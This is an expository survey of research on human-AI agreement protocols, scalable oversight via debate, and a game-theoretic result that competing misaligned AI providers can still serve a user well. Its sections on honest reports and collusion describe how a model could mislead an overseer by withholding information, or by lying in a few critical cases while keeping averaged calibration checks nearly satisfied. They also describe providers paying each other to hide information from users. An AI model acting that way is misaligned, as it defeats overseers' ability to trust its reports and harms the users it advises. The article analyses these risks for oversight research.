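Rafael Frongillo, Eric Neyman and Bo Waggoner had already shown in 2023 that agreement between Bayesians implies accuracy if their information consists of substitutes, meaning that one party's data improve the prediction no more when added to the other's than they would alone. For example, if two doctors have read the same scan, the second opinion adds less once you have the first.

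Substitutes always satisfy the weak learning condition. If the pooled data gain γ over a constant guess, that gain is what Alice's data achieve alone plus what Bob's then add. Because the two are substitutes, Bob's data add no more than they would achieve alone, so at least one of the two must gain γ/2 or more alone. But the condition can also hold without substitutes. In the example with the instruments, Alice's reading is useless alone but extremely useful alongside Bob's, so the two are not substitutes, yet linear rules with bounded weights still satisfy the condition.

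The weaker condition guarantees accuracy only against a weaker benchmark. Frongillo and his colleagues proved that the parties reach the best prediction possible from everything they know. The newer theorem shows only that they match the best rule in a chosen class, such as the bounded linear rules, but it requires no assumption about the distribution. For perfect Bayesians who share a prior, it implies that a long enough conversation produces predictions at least about as accurate as those of the best bounded linear rule on the pooled data, whatever the prior is.

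### When a few bits would be enough

In *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening*, Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues (2026) asked whether agreement is the right way to pool information at all. In their model, Alice and Bob each observe something and exchange messages, and all parties receive the same reward from the resulting action. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the fewest bits any protocol needs to reach a given reward.

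They showed that weak learning implies that a short protocol exists. With four possible treatments, a target of 90% of the maximum reward and w(0.1) = 0.05, the protocol needs at most 72 bits, no matter how many different things the parties might observe. Assuming that a short protocol exists is weaker than assuming weak learning, because the modulo-2 problem violates the weak learning condition but can be solved with one bit from each side.

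Exchanging recommended actions can do very badly on such problems. Suppose each party sees a random number from 0 to 99 and they must name the sum modulo 100, with a slightly higher reward when the answer is 0. Either number alone leaves every sum equally likely, so both recommend 0 for the extra reward. They agree immediately, never change their minds, and are right 1% of the time. If each had instead sent its number, which takes seven bits, both would have known the sum.

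Agreement can also be temporary. In another example, two parties each see a number from 1 to k. The numbers are either equal or one apart, and the parties must say which. Any particular equal pair is somewhat more common than any particular unequal pair, but a number in the middle has two unequal neighbours, so whoever sees it recommends "different". Someone who sees 1 or k has only one such neighbour and recommends "equal". Each round of recommendations reveals only whether a number is at the edge of the remaining range, and the range shrinks by one at each end. If k is 1,000 and both numbers are near 500, both parties recommend "different" for about 500 rounds before the question is settled. They could settle it with two bits by each saying whether their number is odd or even.

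Bedaywi and colleagues offer an alternative algorithm that sorts each party's observations into a few groups, so that replacing the observations with their groups hardly changes the reward of any short protocol. The parties then report their groups. This comes close to any target reward that a short protocol can reach, but the number of bits can grow exponentially with the length of the shortest protocol that reaches it. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can avoid this growth in general when the decisions must be perfect.

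Their algorithm needs the joint distribution and a complete list of possible observations, and its running time grows with the length of that list. That may suit a group of drones with known sensors. Nobody can list a doctor's possible impressions, but *Collaborative Prediction* requires only that each party learn from its own data.

### Debate and scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on work that people cannot reliably check, such as a very long proof or a large program. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as one approach. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one that persuades the judge. The hope is that refuting a lie is easier than defending one, so the judge can reach the right verdict on a question she could not have answered alone.

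In the multi-agent debate that Collina and her colleagues discuss in their 2024 paper, several language models answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. They have no judge to persuade and gain nothing by exposing each other's mistakes. Agreement protocols are closer to this than to debate before a judge, because they assume that everyone wants an accurate answer. The human contributes her own information instead of judging an argument between others.

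Agreement protocols appeal to an overseer because she doesn't have to read the model's data or trust its explanations. *Collaborative Prediction* cites studies in which explanations had mixed results and sometimes misled people. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg proved that any method of combining a human's prediction and a model's without interaction must sometimes do worse than the worse of the two, unless it always follows the same party. *Collaborative Prediction* offers conversation as a way around this limit, because each party can reconsider its own data in light of the other's prediction.

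However, the overseer gets a better prediction without the reasons for it. If the two settle on 62%, she cannot tell whether the model relied on a symptom or on a clerical error in the records. She can assess the model only by its past accuracy, while a judge in a debate can at least examine the arguments.

### Tests with language models

Maze experiments by Shi and colleagues give some support to the idea that short messages can work better than explanations. The researchers ran each method ten times on each of 30 six-by-six mazes. In one comparison, each model received its partner's full response, including the reasoning it chose or was asked to share. GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano then solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% when it saw the whole maze itself. Both models did better when they exchanged corrected probabilities.

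They also tried estimating a model's uncertainty by sampling ten answers and reporting how often each move came up. For GPT-4.1-mini, this did about as well as the correction, at roughly ten times the cost. For GPT-5.4-nano, it was no better than asking the model to state its probabilities, and the estimates from sampling were often overconfident.

None of these methods did nearly as well as small networks trained directly on mazes. The correction can repair a biased probability, but it cannot add information about the maze that the message lacks. The experiment is also an easy case for oversight. Both partners had the same goal, and Shi and colleagues could fit the correction only because they knew the right moves in the training mazes. The experiment had no human participants. In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina and her co-authors expected realistic trials with people to be difficult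 and suggested starting with models that handle different kinds of data, such as scans and doctors' notes.

### Outcomes that nobody reveals

The main protocol, like the earlier one, needs the true outcome after every conversation. But it may be years before anyone can reliably tell whether a research plan contains a subtle flaw. An overseer could use her own later verdict in place of the true outcome, but the parties would then learn to predict that verdict, including its mistakes.

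A simpler version of the protocol partly avoids this problem. The parties train on a fixed set of cases with known outcomes, then discuss new cases without learning the answers. The guarantee holds for the new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the training cases. An overseer might train on problems that people can check and then use the protocol on harder ones, but the change in difficulty breaks this assumption, and the theorem does not establish how accuracy would change.

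*Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) also relies on feedback. The human and the AI take turns proposing sets of possible answers, along with written messages, and see the right answer at the end. The framework makes no assumption about how the human responds to the AI, so she doesn't have to be calibrated.

### Agreement about many objectives

In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) used agreement to analyse alignment. In this framework, N agents, including people and AI systems, must come within ε of each other on M objectives with probability at least 1 − δ. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi proved a lower bound on the communication this requires. With enough agents or objectives, the agents cannot avoid this communication, however rational they are and however much computing power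 they have.

*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, a post about the same framework, explains why lower bounds are worth seeking. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, and an upper bound on one method cannot show that alignment is hard for every method. The result is a warning against trying to get very many parties to agree on very many aims at once, but it does not imply that a doctor and a model must struggle to agree on one diagnosis.

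The protocols of Collina and her colleagues are consistent with this, since their limits also grow with the number of quantities and parties. But they start from an easier problem, because a later outcome shows whose prediction was closer. In their setting, agreement matters because it reduces error. Nayebi's criterion is agreement on the objectives, and people can agree on an objective they later regret.

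### Honest reports

The protocols in *Collaborative Prediction* assume that both sides take part honestly. Collina and her co-authors consider this a safety gap because a capable AI might steer the conversation towards its own aims. They call for protocols that a strategic participant cannot exploit.

Calibration offers some protection against a misleading model. If a model repeatedly predicts a 70% chance of illness for patients who turn out to be ill 30% of the time, its record will soon be visibly bad. But a model can also mislead by withholding information. If it simply repeats the doctor's last prediction and she is calibrated, the model is calibrated too and they agree at once, but she has learned nothing from it. The stricter condition of no conversation swap regret rules this out if the model's data could have improved the prediction. To check that condition, though, the doctor would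 have to know what the model could have predicted from its data, and the protocol was meant to spare her from examining those data.

The guarantees also concern averages over many cases. In a record of 10,000 cases, one confident and completely false prediction raises the average squared error by at most 0.0001. A model that reported honestly in all but a few critical cases would therefore satisfy the conditions almost perfectly. An overseer who fears deception in those cases needs another safeguard, such as an independent check before anyone acts on the prediction.

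## Emergent Alignment via Competition: many misaligned models and one user

Agreement protocols assume the AI reports its predictions honestly, but an AI provider may have reasons to mislead its users. For example, a drug company that sponsors a medical model may want it to favour the company's own drugs. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues asked whether a user can still get good advice when several such providers compete. They proved that, under certain conditions, she does nearly as well as she would with a single AI that had exactly her utility function, even if no provider has a utility function close to hers.

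### The game

The model builds on Bayesian persuasion, which Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow introduced in 2011. In their model, an informed sender commits to a rule for what it will report, and a receiver who knows the rule updates her beliefs and acts. For example, the sender might be a prosecutor who designs an investigation to sway a judge. Collina and colleagues allow several senders, multi-round conversations and a user who has her own information.

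Each provider first deploys a model, which commits the provider to a conversation rule that fixes how the model will reply to any conversation so far. The user sees all the rules and plans how to question the models. Then a case arises, such as a patient to treat. The user has some of the facts about the case, and the models have others. She talks to each model privately for a fixed number of rounds, and she can use one model's answers when she questions another. Finally she acts, and she and every provider receive utilities that depend on her action and the true state of the world. The providers want to influence what she does, whereas the AI systems in a debate compete to win the judge's verdict.

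The theorems cover every Nash equilibrium among the providers. At least one equilibrium exists whenever a model can tell the user everything relevant, because if two providers both do so, neither can affect her decision by stopping.

### Market alignment

The main condition is market alignment. Write u(a, y) for the user's utility when she takes action a in state y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for provider i's. The market is aligned within ε if there are non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that

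|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

Suppose drug A is worth 0.6 to a patient and drug B is worth 0.5. Each drug's maker cares about the patient's health as much as she does, but adds 0.2 for a sale of its own drug and subtracts 0.2 for a sale of its rival's. The maker of A therefore values the two drugs at 0.8 and 0.3, and the maker of B values them at 0.4 and 0.7. Both makers are badly misaligned, and B's maker even prefers the drug that is worse for the patient. But averaging their utilities cancels the commercial interests and gives 0.6 for A and 0.5 for B, the same as the patient's own utilities, so ε is 0.

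Opposed interests alone would not be enough. If the makers cared only about sales, A's maker would value drug A at 1 and drug B at 0 for every patient, and B's maker would do the reverse. No weighted average of these values could reflect which drug suits which patient.

### Why competition helps the user

Suppose half of all patients are like the one above, and the values are reversed for the other half, so B is the better drug for them. Only the models can tell the two types apart. An aligned model would reveal the type, and patients would get 0.6. Each maker would also average 0.6, getting 0.8 when its own drug is the better one and 0.4 when it isn't.

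Suppose that both models hide the type and every patient takes drug A. Average utility is then 0.55 for patients, 0.75 for A's maker and 0.35 for B's maker. This is not an equilibrium, because B's maker could raise its utility to 0.6 by deploying a model that reveals the type. Nor is any other outcome that gives patients less than 0.6 on average. Since patients' utility is the average of the makers', at least one maker must also get less than 0.6, and it would gain by revealing the type.

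The general proof has the same structure. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the aligned rule, which an AI with the user's utility function would choose. This gives one inequality per provider, and Collina and colleagues average them using the market alignment weights. On each side of the averaged inequality, the providers' average utility is within ε of the user's, apart from a constant that cancels. The user's equilibrium utility is therefore at least the aligned benchmark minus 2ε, even if nobody knows the weights.

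The averaging works only if the outcome after a switch is the same whichever provider switches. This holds in the example because a patient who learns her type takes the right drug, whichever model she learns it from. More generally, it holds whenever an aligned model could lead the user to the best action given all the information that she and the models have. It can fail if messages are too short for that, because the user would then combine the aligned model's partial advice with the other models' messages, and which other models remain depends on which provider switched.

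### Advice without competition

Hearing from opposed advisers doesn't help enough if each ignores the other. Collina and colleagues give the example of a judge who gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, when two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor's and the defence lawyer's utilities add up to hers. A prosecutor who ignores the defence reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway. A defence lawyer who ignores the prosecutor reports "innocent" for every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones. A defendant reported innocent is then equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge acquits. She averages 5/3, instead of the 2 she would get if she always judged correctly. Competition would end this, because revealing who is guilty would double the prosecutor's payoff, from 2/3 to 4/3.

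With only one AI, a user may learn even less. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, Yachbes and Tardos (2026) studied a user who guesses a string of bits with advice from an AI that knows the string and wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. They proved that when the AI uses a rule that is best for itself, she gets at most 3/2 times as many bits right as she would without advice. If the bits are independent, she gains nothing. The earlier example of the judge who convicted 60 of 100 defendants when only 30 were guilty is the one-bit case. She was right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone.

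Correlated bits can help her, because a message that pushes one guess towards 1 may also carry information about the others. In a six-bit example, her expected score rises from 3.1 to 3.9, a ratio of 39/31 (about 1.26), which rules out a general limit of 5/4. An aligned AI would have told her all six bits. Yachbes and Tardos present their work as a complement to the competition theorems, not a correction, and leave open the case of several competing senders.

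### A user who chooses by softmax

Suppose that even an aligned model could teach the user only roughly how good each action is. Her estimates would depend slightly on which provider switched to the aligned rule, and when two actions are nearly tied, a slight difference can flip her choice. Collina and colleagues avoid these sudden flips with a softmax rule, under which she picks each action with probability proportional to exp(λ × its estimated utility). If λ is 10 and she estimates the utilities of two drugs at 0.6 and 0.5, she picks the first 73% of the time, and a small change in her estimates barely changes that probability. She also reports her current estimates honestly in every round. Economists use softmax to model imperfect rationality, but a user could also deliberately choose by softmax and report honestly.

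If her information and the models' are substitutes, honest conversation makes her estimates accurate. After K rounds with |A| possible actions, her loss compared with knowing everything is at most

2ε + 2(x + δ) + (exp(4λx) − 1) + δ + ln|A|/λ,

where x = 10ζ^(1/3), ζ = √(3|A|/(Kδ)), and δ is the allowed chance that the conversation fails to reach agreement. With two actions and δ = 0.1, bringing x down to 0.1 takes about 6 × 10¹³ rounds. Even then the bound is empty. A small λ makes her choices too random and a large λ makes them too sensitive, and no value brings the total below 1, which is the most she could lose anyway. The theorem establishes that with enough rounds and a suitable λ the loss approaches at most 2ε, but the bound is too loose to be of practical use.

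### A user who picks one AI

The third version needs fewer assumptions. The user evaluates all the models, picks the one that gives her the highest expected utility, and then consults only that one, as a hospital might sign a contract after a trial period. The other providers still care about what she does.

If she were doing worse than the aligned benchmark, any provider could win her by switching to the aligned rule. Her decisions would then depend only on that rule, not on who deployed it or what the other models say. The condition the first theorem assumed therefore holds automatically, and she again gets at least the benchmark minus 2ε, however short the messages and whatever the distribution of cases. If short messages would prevent even an aligned AI from telling her everything, the benchmark is lower too. The proof only needs the market-alignment approximation to hold on average over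 the outcomes that occur in equilibrium and those that would occur under the aligned rule.

### The experiments

Collina and colleagues tested whether a weighted combination of misaligned utilities can come close to a person's. In one test, they asked GPT-4.1-mini to score 1,000 moral scenarios in the ETHICS dataset from 0 to 100 as "an everyday person with common sense", and used these scores in place of a human's. GPT-4.1 then rephrased the prompt in 100 ways, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the scenarios again under each version, producing 100 slightly different "personas". A second test used films from MovieLens, with the average rating by real viewers as the target.

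They fitted the weights on part of the data and measured the error on the rest. On ETHICS, the best weighted combination of all 100 personas had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single persona's. On MovieLens, the error was 71% lower when the weights had to add up to 1 and 75% lower when they only had to be non-negative. The results were similar when the personas came from six quite different prompts, which described characters such as a utilitarian and a legal analyst for ETHICS, or fans of different film genres for MovieLens.

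A third test used OpinionQA, a dataset of answers to American opinion polls by people and by nine language models, all from 2023 or earlier. For 50 random respondents in each of four surveys, the best non-negative combination of the models' answers matched the person's answers better than any single model did, and the fit generally improved with more models.

These tests measure average error, but ε in the definition is the largest error across all actions and states. A mean squared error of 0.01 over 1,000 scenarios can mean being completely wrong on ten of them. The weaker, averaged condition for the user who picks one AI is closer to what the tests measure, but it averages over the decisions she would face in equilibrium, which the tests didn't sample. The ETHICS result is also less informative than the MovieLens one, because the "human" was the same language model as the personas, given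 a slightly different prompt.

The researchers also simulated the game in which the user picks one AI, using small tables of utilities for up to six AIs. Each AI started with the rule it would choose as a monopolist. The AIs the user had not picked then took turns making offers that were better for both her and themselves. Her utility never fell below the theoretical bound and sometimes equalled it. In most cases, adding a second AI helped her considerably. The simulations suggest that simple bargaining can reach a good equilibrium in small games, but they did not test deployed models.

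### Are the models' errors independent?

In the drug example, market alignment comes from rival commercial interests. Collina and colleagues also suggest that it could come from failed attempts at alignment. If every developer aims at the user's utility function and misses at random, the misses cancel in the average. For independent and unbiased errors, they show that the condition holds with probability at least 1 − δ once the number of models exceeds

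(ln(2|A||Y|) − ln δ) / (2ε²),

where |A| and |Y| are the numbers of actions and states. With 10 of each, ε = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, this comes to 415 models. Halving ε raises it to 1,659. The formula is only a sufficient condition, and well-chosen weights may do the job with far fewer models, as they did with two drug makers.

Real models' errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend across 130 models.

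*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.591 between different models' errors on estimation questions, so averaging 30 answers from different models is worth only about 1.65 independent answers. By the same calculation, averaging answers from 415 models would be worth about 1.7. Choosing models from different families helps only a little. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) found that it lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26 by one measure. At 0.26, averaging answers from any number of models would still be worth fewer than four independent answers.

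Correlated errors weaken the case for averaging, but market alignment needs only some weighting to work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Similarly, the simple average of the MovieLens personas was worse than the best persona, while the best weighted combination was much better.

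Errors that all models share are more damaging. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and found that all of them failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, more than twice the rate predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) found that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all overestimated the probability of the events they forecast, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, and that their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77.

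The theorem's guarantee weakens when the drug makers share a bias. Suppose the patient could also choose physiotherapy, which is worth 0.7 to her but only 0.2 to either drug maker. Every weighted average of the makers' utilities then ranks physiotherapy last. The best achievable ε is at least 0.1, so the theorem allows a loss of 0.2, which is the whole gap between her best and worst treatments. Adding more drug makers with the same bias would not improve the guarantee.

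These studies all measure factual mistakes, whereas market alignment concerns what providers want. A model can be wrong about Colombian law and still share the user's aims. But developers who train on similar data with similar methods may well make similar mistakes about values too, and the hope that a large enough market will be aligned by chance depends on those mistakes being different. Collina and colleagues leave open how to audit a market for alignment, and what training methods or regulation would make it more likely.

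### Collusion and commitment

In a Nash equilibrium, no provider can gain by changing only its own rule, so the theorems don't directly cover providers who act together. In an exactly aligned market, providers cannot all gain from a plan that hurts the user, because her utility is a weighted average of theirs. But one provider could pay another. In the example where every patient takes drug A, A's maker gains 0.15 compared with honest advice and B's maker loses 0.25. If a unit of utility is worth ten times as much money to A's maker because it is a much larger company, it can easily pay B's maker to stay silent. Collina's work on pricing algorithms also suggests that sellers may settle into outcomes that hurt buyers without agreeing to.

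It is also unclear how providers would find an equilibrium. Yachbes and Tardos cite a proof by Hossain and colleagues that in games with several senders, even computing one sender's best response is NP-hard. Collina and colleagues accept that their analysis assumes implausible amounts of computation by both the providers and a user who must draw correct conclusions from everything she hears. The game also assumes a common prior, which Collina had worked to avoid in her other research.

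The assumption that providers commit is more realistic for some products than for others. Training a model is slow and expensive, so its weights stay fixed while users learn how it behaves. But if an agent remembers past sessions and changes its behaviour, a user can't count on it to keep following the rule she evaluated. Collina and her co-authors suggest that models of "cheap talk", in which nobody commits in advance, may suit such agents better, but they prove nothing about that case.

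### Users with different values

The theorems concern a single user, or many with the same utility function. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends them to users who want different things. Suppose providers can give each user a different conversation rule, and a version of market alignment holds for each user separately. Then, in every equilibrium, every user does nearly as well as she would with an AI aligned to her that knows only what all the relevant providers know. Personalization lets a provider win over one badly served user without changing what it tells anyone else.

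If every user gets the same model, as with open weights, this can fail. Suppose two users each want to know a fact, and each provider would like to inform one of them but cares twice as much about keeping the other ignorant. Each provider gets 2/3 if both users stay ignorant and 1/3 if both learn the fact, so silence is an equilibrium. The users may get almost nothing, although an aligned model would have given them everything they wanted. When a model can reveal all its information, a stronger condition can prevent this, namely that each provider's utility is itself a weighted sum of the users' utilities. But adding a user can undo that protection. In one example, a provider stops sharing information to keep a new user ignorant, and the original user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3. With personalised models, existing users keep their guarantees no matter who joins.

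Collina and colleagues tested both conditions on OpinionQA, with demographic groups as the users. For personalised models, the fit improved as they added language models, though some groups remained harder to match, such as people who call themselves very conservative. Errors were about 30–40% larger under the stronger condition. Its guarantee also multiplies the error by a factor that grows when no provider gives much weight to a particular group. With the best single model, this factor was about 7 for the worst-served group, so an error ε of 0.05 would already allow a loss of 0.7. With the worst single model, it was over 10,000, but adding one or two more models reduced it by orders of magnitude. The researchers acknowledge that their average errors are only a lower bound on the worst-case error in the theorems.
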